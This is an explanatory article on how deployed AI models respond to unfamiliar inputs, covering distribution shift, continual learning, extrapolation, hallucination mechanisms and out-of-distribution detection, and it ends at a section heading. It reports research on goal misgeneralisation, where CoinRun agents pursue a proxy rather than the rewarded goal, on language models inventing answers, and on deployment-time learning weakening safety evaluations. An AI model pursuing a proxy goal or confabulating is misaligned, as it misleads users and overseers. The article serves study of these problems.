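# How deployed AI models handle unfamiliar inputs, and whether their internal representations can be safely revised in use

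## What is an unfamiliar input, and what can change in a deployed model?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as telling a fox from a dog or continuing a sentence, from examples instead of rules written by its developers. The developers run a training process that adjusts a very large set of stored numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. They then deploy the trained network, which means they put it into use. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next.

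Once deployed, a network receives inputs that nobody picked for it. Many resemble its training examples, but some do not, such as a slang word that spread last month or a scan from a new make of hospital scanner. The network computes an output anyway. Researchers want to know what happens inside the network when it processes an unfamiliar input, and whether developers could let it change in response without damaging what already worked. Most commercial models do not change between releases, and much of current safety testing relies on that.

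### Three kinds of shift

Training examples come from some process, such as crawling the web or collecting a hospital's scans. That process produces some inputs often, some rarely and some never, and this pattern of frequencies is the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one that the process would rarely or never have produced. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

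*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for models that handle images and text together, formally defines two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance, so their frequencies P(x) differ, but P(y|x), the probability that y is the correct answer for input x, stays the same. For example, a network that learned to name animals from daylight photographs might receive infrared pictures from a trail camera. A fox looks different in infrared, but the correct answer is still "fox".

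A semantic shift brings in new categories. If the same network learned the names of twenty European mammals and the camera photographs a tapir, none of its twenty possible answers is right. Lin and colleagues' formula requires that the old and new sets of categories not overlap. This condition fits benchmarks better than it fits a forest, where the camera may photograph both foxes and tapirs. New categories can also closely resemble old ones. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of unseen dog breeds for a model that learned other breeds, and treats medical conditions that look alike as an even harder case.

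The remaining shift changes P(y|x), the link between input and answer. The correct answer to "Who is the country's prime minister?" may change after an election, even though the question stays the same. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests this kind of shift using four snapshots of Wikipedia from between 20 November 2025 and 1 February 2026. It extracts the facts whose values changed from one snapshot to the next. It also sets aside facts that stayed the same throughout, to check whether teaching a model the new facts damages its knowledge of the unchanged ones.

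A change in the link between an input and its correct answer is easy to overlook, because the input itself may be familiar. For example, people asked who the prime minister was long before the election. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar inputs would not flag the question, and the model would give the answer that was correct before the election.

### Why the boundary blurs for models that learned from the web

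A researcher can look through the twenty-mammal network's training photographs for tapirs. The same check fails for a large language model in several ways.

The most obvious obstacle to telling whether an input is unfamiliar is secrecy about training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call a training distribution fully observable if outsiders have a representative sample of it, partially observable if they have only summary statistics or a skewed part, and unobservable if they have no sample. They note that the main training data of proprietary models is often not fully observable, in which case nobody outside the company can check how rare a given input was.

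A modern language model also has more than one training distribution, because it learns first from a huge body of text (pretraining), then from example instructions and responses, and then from human preferences between answers. Wang and colleagues therefore define "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if, for instance, its probability under that stage's data falls below a chosen threshold. A request for code in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike the instruction examples. If the model fails on such a request, the problem is in following the instruction, and more knowledge about code would not help.

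Setting a probability threshold is also difficult. Almost any prompt of a few hundred words is a sequence nobody has written before, and its probability is tiny even if it is an ordinary email. Rarity therefore has to be defined by some feature of the input, such as its topic, format or combination of ideas, and the data alone does not determine which feature to use.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, observes that a broad training mixture makes many domains more familiar to a model, since it may already have processed similar language, code or reasoning. It also notes that the inputs a language model receives in use depend partly on the model's own behaviour, so those inputs keep changing.

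Lin and colleagues drop lists of categories and instead ask whether models that learned from web images captured an object's meaning well enough in training. They count two kinds of object as out-of-distribution: those that are present but peripheral to the scene, and those in an unusual form. Several image-text models score candidate objects. Objects that the models agree are out-of-distribution go into the hard set, and those they disagree on go into the easier one, with a human check afterwards. This produces about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. The drawback is that "unfamiliar" comes to mean something more like "whatever existing models match poorly", which is close to a measure of difficulty. For open models, Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap in meaning between their questions and the training data. For closed models, they have to infer unfamiliarity from a similar drop in performance,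 which is weaker evidence.

For models trained on web-scale data, unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Calling an input unfamiliar is meaningful only if we specify how it differs from the training data and which training stage we are comparing it with.

### Weights, layers and representations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms every list and mixes in information from other tokens. The model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

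A representation is the pattern of activity by which a network encodes an input or concept at a given layer. Unlike the stored weights, it exists only while the network is processing something. The same weights can produce one representation of the word "strawberry" in a jam recipe and a different one in a description of someone's hair. Researchers can record these patterns and measure the distances between them.

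During training, an algorithm computes the loss, a number for how wrong the network's output is compared with the example, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. One form that needs less computation, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra set on top of them. The news outlet Transformer's explainer *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook.

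A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. Commercial chatbots are normally frozen. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, according to Transformer, though developers may later collect such feedback and train a new version on it.

### Three places for something new

Suppose a company launches a wireless speaker called "strawberry" months after a language model finished training. The model's weights contain plenty of information about the fruit but none about the speaker. Wang and colleagues stress that adjusting a model cannot supply a fact missing from both the model and the data used to adjust it. Someone has to provide the information, which can then go in three places.

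A user can give a word a new meaning by typing "strawberry is the name of our new speaker". The sentence enters the context window, the text that the model can process at once. As the network computes its reply, its activity can reflect the new meaning, and it may answer questions about the speaker sensibly. This is called in-context learning, in which the prompt changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. The new meaning is lost when the conversation ends. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the context window as the fastest of the three places to reach and the most volatile. The window has a hard limit on length, and very long contexts dilute the model's attention to any one part.

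Alternatively, the software around the model can save the sentence in external memory and put it back into the context later. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude models create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. In the consumer product, users can open those files and correct or delete them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The note about the speaker survives from one day to the next, but the network has to read it afresh each time. If the software fails to fetch the right file, the model will again take "strawberry" to mean the fruit.

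Repeated rewriting can also erase information from stored text. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, one method stored what it learned in a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and revised that prompt for each new subject. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly to its starting level after the method moved on to biology.

The developer's other option is to fine-tune the model on manuals, reviews and sample questions about the speaker. This stores the association in the weights, so the model can use it in a new conversation without a reminder in the prompt. Hou and colleagues judge that storing information in weights takes the most resources but gives the most stable recall. The change affects everyone who uses that version of the model and lasts until a later update disturbs it. It is also harder to undo. The Oxford Martin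 AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts a harmful document, which an operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody can yet remove reliably by editing the network. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them instead, but this also removes everything else the model learned from the update.

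A change to a model's weights lasts only if someone keeps it. Test-time training updates the weights on the current input, or on related examples, before the model answers. In-place TTT, one of the methods in the Wikipedia experiment, is a form of test-time training that resets the weights between inputs.

A deployed model also doesn't automatically store information from its context in its weights. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, compare current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose a way for models to consolidate what they picked up in context. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes another, in which a model learns to write instructions for its own weight updates. The model is rewarded for absorbing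 the current text and penalised for forgetting earlier texts. Both methods are research proposals.

Such work belongs to continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of new data while keeping what the model learned before. In the classical version that Hou and colleagues describe, the model updates its weights on one task after another, with little or no access to the earlier data, and the aim is to keep the total error low over every task so far. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Hou and colleagues also extend the term to systems that accumulate memory files and tools around an unchanged network. This wider usage is reasonable, but it makes "the model learns from its users" ambiguous. The phrase can mean that the system saves notes in a text file that anyone can read, or that its weights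 change, which produces a network that nobody has tested in its present form.

### What freezing gives an evaluator

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the current routine as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute tests one fixed set of weights for dangerous abilities, the developer releases those weights, and the findings apply until the next release. If a model kept learning from its users, it would gradually become different from the one the institute tested.

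The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that outsiders have little information about how often companies replace the model behind a product. Even if the weights stay fixed, a different memory file in the context can lead the model to give different answers, including ones that no evaluator saw. Evaluators can at least hold the weights constant while they vary the text in the context, and they can read that text.

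### When has a model revised a concept?

A correct answer about the speaker does not show that the model's concept of "strawberry" has changed, because the model might have copied a phrase from the prompt. Three tests together give a stricter standard.

One test is to record the network's activity on the word "strawberry" in sentences about the product, before and after the news, and check whether it has moved closer to the activity for "speaker" and "headphones". Sentences about jam should still produce the fruit pattern. If they do not, the model has lost a concept rather than revised one.

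Another question is whether the model uses the new structure in other tasks. To answer "My strawberry fell in the bath, what should I do?", it has to give advice about electronics that the announcement didn't include. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if a researcher can read it out of the network but the network does not use it. A flexibly deployable representation also works in contexts other than the one that created it. When prompts assigned ordinary words to positions on a grid or a line, the representations in the open models tested rearranged to match, but stayed largely inert.

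The last test is whether the change persists. The researcher opens a new session, with no announcement in the prompt and no memory file for the model to fetch, and asks about the bath again.

Learning within one context can pass the test of movement, and perhaps that of use, but it fails on persistence because the change ends with the context. With external memory, the system keeps the information but the network has to rebuild the representation on every reading, so whether it passes depends on whether "the model" means the network or the product around it. Fine-tuning is the only one of the three that can pass all the tests for the network itself, though it may not. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports that training methods which pull a model towards its own earlier outputs accumulated knowledge steadily but struggled to replace outdated facts. A fine-tuned network might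 also reproduce the sentence "strawberry is a wireless speaker" in every session for a year and still give advice suited to fruit when a user says they dropped a strawberry in the bath.

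## What does a frozen network do with an unfamiliar input?

When the twenty-mammal network receives its photograph of a tapir, its last layer computes twenty raw scores, called logits. A formula called softmax converts these into twenty probabilities that add up to 1, so the network divides all of the probability among animals that are not in the picture.

How the network divides the probability among animals depends on its design and on how the input differs from the training data. The output may settle near a fixed guess that hardly depends on the picture, or it may increasingly favour one animal as the input moves away from the training data. In other cases, the network handles the input competently but follows a rule that only worked in training.

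### Falling back on a constant guess

Imagine that a network had to produce the same output for every input. The best it could do is the output with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution. In symbols,

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, L is the loss, and argmin means the value of f that makes the average smallest. The inputs themselves do not appear in the formula.

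Suppose 50% of a network's training photographs show foxes, 30% show badgers and 20% show hares. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A constant output (p₁, p₂, p₃) therefore has an average loss of −0.5 log p₁ − 0.3 log p₂ − 0.2 log p₃. This is lowest at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where it is about 1.03, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, the best constant output is the average of the training answers.

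Kang and colleagues hypothesize that outputs tend to approach this constant as inputs become less like the training data, at least when each input consists of many numbers, as an image does. If they are right, a strange enough picture would get roughly (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) whatever it showed.

They tested the hypothesis on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and nine distribution shifts. For example, networks trained on photographs received sketches and other artistic renditions, and a network that estimates age received blurred faces. The image networks used two common convolutional designs, ResNet and VGG, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Some networks classified inputs, some predicted rewards, and others predicted a number and a standard deviation.

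Kang and colleagues measured how unusual each new dataset was by training a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the optimal constant solution. Networks that predict a standard deviation predicted larger ones as the inputs became more unusual. This counts against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just shrink the outputs towards zero. Shrinkage could explain the classifiers' outputs, because equal logits give every class the same probability, but it would have reduced the predicted standard deviations.

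The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only new reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks often assign lower confidence to examples they misclassify, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

A layer multiplies the incoming representation φ by its weights W, then adds constants b, called biases, which are the same for every input. Under the proposed mechanism, training makes W respond strongly to the few directions of activity that training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input produces more activity in other directions, so Wφ is small and b makes up more of the total. The next layer then receives a weaker signal, and the effect builds up across layers.

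Kang and colleagues tested networks on rotated digits and noisy pictures. In the later layers, Wφ, the product of the weights and the representation, shrank as the distortion increased, and less of the representation lay along the directions to which the weights responded. They also calculated that if the representation at a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants, the output would be close to the optimal constant solution, the single answer that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. Wφ also shrank on sketches in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs.

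*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a compatible explanation based on training. It expresses a network's prediction as a sum of contributions from the training examples, each weighted by how similar the network treats that example and the new input as being. Inputs that use directions absent from the training data receive weak or ambiguous contributions.

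Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced stronger activity than ordinary digits and moved the output away from the constant. The output of the network that estimates age drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but the predicted ages rose as they added speckled noise. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, though they did not test this.

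### When a constant guess leads to caution

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. If a network's output probabilities have drifted to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its best answer is "fox", with an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. It should abstain, since answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it answers "fox".

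Kang and colleagues compared such a classifier with a network that predicts the reward for every available action, including abstaining. In the fox example, this network's optimal constant solution would be −1.5 for "fox", −2.5 for "badger", −3 for "hare" and 0 for abstaining. As its output drifts towards these numbers, abstaining becomes the highest-scoring action. On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier never did. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images.

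Falling back on the constant is not always cautious, though. If 95% of a hospital's training scans show healthy lungs, the optimal constant solution gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95. Under the same scoring rule, answering "healthy" has an expected value of 0.75, so a network that fell back on the constant would report a strange scan as healthy. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Exactness at Inference* that people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurdly large one.

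### Growing more confident with distance

Earlier work had found nearly the opposite behaviour. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks whose units use the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

To see what happens far from the data, choose a direction v and let the input be tv, where t grows. A unit in the first layer computes t(w·v) + c, where w is its list of weights and c is its bias. Once t is large enough, the sign of this sum stops changing, so the unit stays on or stays off. The units that stay on change in a straight line as t grows. The same argument then applies to the second layer, and to each one after it. Beyond some distance no unit switches again, and the whole network reduces to

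f(tv) = ta + b,

where a and b are fixed lists with one number for each class.

Unless two classes have exactly the same slope in a, the gap between their logits keeps growing as a increases. For two classes whose logits differ by t, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.99 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The network reaches this confidence by extending a straight line, without any evidence about such inputs.

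The argument shows only that the straight line starts eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the slope settles quickly for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, with an error proportional to 1/t. They also show that the network extrapolates correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training examples cover every direction.

Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them on larger inputs. At x = 3 the curve has a slope of 6, so a ReLU network continues along roughly the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and the error grows as x increases. A network with GELU units, a smoother alternative common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. One with sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off at around 20. All three networks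 fitted the training range almost perfectly.

Better accuracy on familiar inputs may not improve a network's output on unfamiliar ones, because several rules may fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a polynomial that closely matches it between −π and π. The two differ by about 0.007 at x = π and by about 11.9 at x = 2π. If the measurements contain enough noise, no test within the training range can determine which of the two produced them.

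Networks can still extrapolate when there is good reason to expect a smooth relationship between input and output. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far beyond the training range a network can extrapolate stably, depending on how regular the target function is. It also notes that networks in scientific applications often extrapolate much further than pessimistic guarantees imply.

Developers can also train networks to be less falsely confident. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to give every class equal probability when shown noise, which also lowered their confidence on several unrelated sets of images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably gets a higher probability than the original classes far from the training data. The network could then assign the tapir to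 the extra class instead of one of the twenty mammals, if it treated the tapir as far enough from that data.

### Why both results can be true

Kang and colleagues found that outputs drift towards a cautious guess, while Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises towards 100% as an input grows without limit. The two results concern different ways of moving away from the training data. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph cannot grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images.

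The images in Kang and colleagues' experiments changed in content, but their pixel values stayed within limits. A sketch of a fox may produce only weak activity in the later layers, so the constants determine most of the output. If we could multiply all the sketch's pixel values by a million, that activity would grow enormously in an ordinary ReLU network and outweigh the constants, so the same network can show both behaviours.

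Rocha and colleagues also attribute the difference to several other features, including softmax and normalisation layers. Softmax cannot fully explain it, because Hein and colleagues' theorem is about softmax probabilities, which can come arbitrarily close to 1. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without normalisation, so normalisation is not essential for the drift.

Normalisation stops outputs from growing without limit. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's activity and divides by its spread. If a very large input doubles in size, the spread roughly doubles too, so the result hardly changes. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average output bounded, however large the input. In their experiments, small networks without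 the step continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off.

The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some networks with layer normalisation can fit the training data perfectly and still produce outputs of unlimited size. Even a bounded output can be confidently wrong, because a logit gap that levels off at 5 still gives a probability of 0.99.

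### Following the wrong rule competently

An agent in a video game can avoid every obstacle in an unfamiliar level and still do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin. They trained a network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The only reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

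The researchers then froze the network and put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training had favoured the intended rule of getting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective from the one its developers rewarded. Their formal definition distinguishes this from incompetence by whether the agent's movements are more probable for something that pursues a reward than for a program with no goal. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require the agent to have a conscious aim.

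They suggest that this can happen only under two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new places, and another objective must be correlated with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common outside games. An objective that is easier to learn or provides more frequent feedback is a likely substitute.

Their other experiments show that the substitute can be hard to guess. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Training had never required it to choose between colour and shape. Another agent, in a different maze, was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers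 reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety an agent needs differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it continued to head for the corner until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area. Developers also have to know which feature to vary. In CoinRun, the researchers knew the coin's position mattered because they had designed the test.

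When the coin is moved, the rest of the screen still looks ordinary, so there is little reason to expect the network's internal activity to weaken as it did for distorted images. The age-estimating network could be a similar case. It may have mistaken noise for wrinkles because the unfamiliar input strongly activated a feature that had been useful in training.

Some researchers have tried to correct the behaviour by letting the agent keep learning. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning on the new levels without any reward information from them. This agent was no longer frozen, so the result does not show that a fixed network would recover by itself.

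### Why language models invent answers

For a chatbot, an unfamiliar input is often a normal-looking question about an obscure person or a recent event. The question is made of ordinary tokens, so the input cannot grow without limit as it does in Hein and colleagues' theorem. The model can produce a fluent reply even if its weights hold no information about the answer.

How a frozen network responds to an unfamiliar input depends partly on its fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined what a model learns from training on questions it cannot answer. Training can link a question to the correct answer if the model already has the relevant knowledge. Otherwise, training can still lower the loss by teaching the model what sort of response usually follows such questions. The researchers call the result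 a "blind guess", meaning the single prediction that would minimize the loss on the unfamiliar examples if the model gave it for all of them.

Researchers trained two versions of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For both versions, the correct answers to the familiar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to the unfamiliar ones were also spread evenly for the first model, but were half B and half C for the second. Both models tended to answer familiar test questions correctly. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

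An experiment with trivia questions showed how developers can use training to change a model's responses to unfamiliar questions. One model was trained to give the correct answer to every training question, and it gave more false answers as test questions became less familiar. A second was trained to reply "I don't know" to the training questions it could not already answer, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but they were assigned to random questions, and its use of the reply did not depend on how familiar a question was. So for a model to say "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar, its training had to pair that reply with the particular questions it could not answer.

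Reinforcement learning gave similar results. When a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3, the model learned to guess. A random choice among four options averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3 for abstaining. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

These findings mean that accurate example answers can train a model to make things up. If a developer fine-tunes a model on detailed biographies containing facts it did not learn in earlier training, the model may learn to supply details whether or not it has them. However, Llama 2 is now an old model. The test questions also resembled the fine-tuning questions in style, so the results are weaker evidence about questions in an unusual format.

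### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a language model's activity into many simpler components. Some components indicated whether the model recognised a person or thing. By changing them, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it did not. The components came from the model before chat training but also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

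Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it which sport a man called Michael Batkin plays. Given the start of a sentence to complete, without the chat format, the model wrote "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

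The chat format itself activates a group of components that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer", so the model refuses by default. Unfamiliar names activate other components that strengthen the refusal. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" components, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these components for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

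The mechanism can fail if the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known entity" components were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name had substituted for knowing the answer, much as moving right had substituted for reaching the coin.

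This explanation is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They use a simplified copy of the model to identify possible mechanisms, then test those mechanisms on the original. To affect the answer, they often had to change the components by much more than their normal range. A simple version of the theory predicts that activating the "unfamiliar name" components for Michael Jordan would produce a refusal, but it did not.

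### Do newer models refuse for the right reason?

When a model refuses to answer, it may be reacting to some feature of the question rather than recognising a gap in its knowledge. Kazei (2026) tested this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some covered well-known facts, some covered obscure facts that the models had probably encountered in training, and others covered events after their training data ended.

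The small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to the other 402. All of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, for example, it confidently named the wrong actor. Kazei concludes that the date of the event, rather than uncertainty about the answer, triggered the refusals.

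Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, and Kazei wrote many of them to elicit refusals. This could have increased refusals for later events, but it does not explain why the model never refused an obscure question about earlier events.

Kazei then changed the model's internal activity just before its first word. On questions that Qwen had previously got wrong, this could make every reply begin with a refusal, but only about a third ended as real refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. A change in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. The altered activity seems to control how the reply starts, and the model's knowledge is apparently stored elsewhere.

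Kazei also tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. On two standard sets of trivia questions, Llama's internal activity before its first word predicted whether its answer would be correct much better than Qwen's did. Llama 3's training included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei notes that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This fits Kang, Wallace and colleagues' finding that it matters which questions are paired with "I don't know" in training. But the comparison cannot establish that the extra training caused the difference, because the three models differ in many other ways. All three are also far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots.

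## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Kazei found that a language model's refusal may depend on a date in the question rather than on a gap in its knowledge. Developers who want a more dependable warning can add a detector, which computes a score for each input from the network's activity and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Finding a score that tracks unfamiliarity is difficult.

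### A score and a threshold

The simplest score is the largest of the network's output probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x).

A detector might flag every input whose maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability the model gives any class, is below 0.7. If a strange picture pushes the output to an optimal constant solution of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the MSP is 0.5 and the detector flags the picture. But if 95% of a hospital's training scans were healthy, the constant solution has an MSP of 0.95, so the detector would miss a strange scan that pushed the output there. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this simple score is still highly competitive with newer ones.

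Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit falls by 5, the probabilities stay the same, although the network's overall response has become weaker. The energy score keeps that information. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input. Logits of (11, 3, 2) and (6, −2, −3) both give the first class a probability of 0.9995, but their energies are about −11 and −6. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real case, in which a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

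The energy score can also fail on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's logits can grow without limit as an input moves away from that data. A very large logit means very low energy, so the detector would rate such an input as extremely familiar.

Other detectors use the representation at a late layer. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the representation e(x) lies from the nearest class average μ_c, relative to how much the training representations normally vary. In squared form it is

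d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where the matrix Σ records the variation in each direction and how the directions vary together. Suppose training representations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, and the two vary independently. Moving 5 units from the average adds 25 to the score in the first direction but only 0.25 in the second.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

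### Why most alarms can be false

AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of alarms that are false does. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 checks 100,000 trail camera photographs, and 100 of them show animals outside the network's twenty mammals. If the detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar photographs follow two bell curves of equal width, it has to flag 14.8% of the familiar photographs to catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar animals. That produces about 14,800 false alarms, so about one alarm in 165 is real.

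In a balanced test set, where half of the photographs are unfamiliar, 86% of the alarms at the same threshold would be correct. A stricter threshold on the trail camera would flag only 1% of the familiar photographs, but it would still produce about 1,000 false alarms and miss 50 of the 100 unfamiliar animals.

### Detection needs an assumption about what lies outside

A detector usually learns from familiar inputs alone, but the best threshold depends on inputs it has never received. For example, a detector might use only body length to flag animals unfamiliar to a network trained on foxes, badgers and hares. Flagging everything longer than a metre works well in a forest where the unfamiliar animals are tapirs, but flags none of them in a forest where they are domestic cats. The training data are identical for both forests, so any learning method has to produce the same detector.

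Fang (2024) studies this difficulty in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory. A problem is learnable in this theory if some method, given enough examples, has a high probability of coming close to the best achievable result. Fang derives a condition that every learnable detection problem must meet, and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings.

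Fang points out that the theorems' conditions may not hold in some practical settings, and works out when detection can be learned there. In the forest example, it could be learned if we knew that every unfamiliar animal is longer than a metre.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that uniform learnability is too strict a standard, because it requires one number of training examples to be enough in every case. Under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the number depend on the case, several negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. But a developer who does not know which case applies may not know how many examples are enough.

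### Uncertainty and distance are not unfamiliarity

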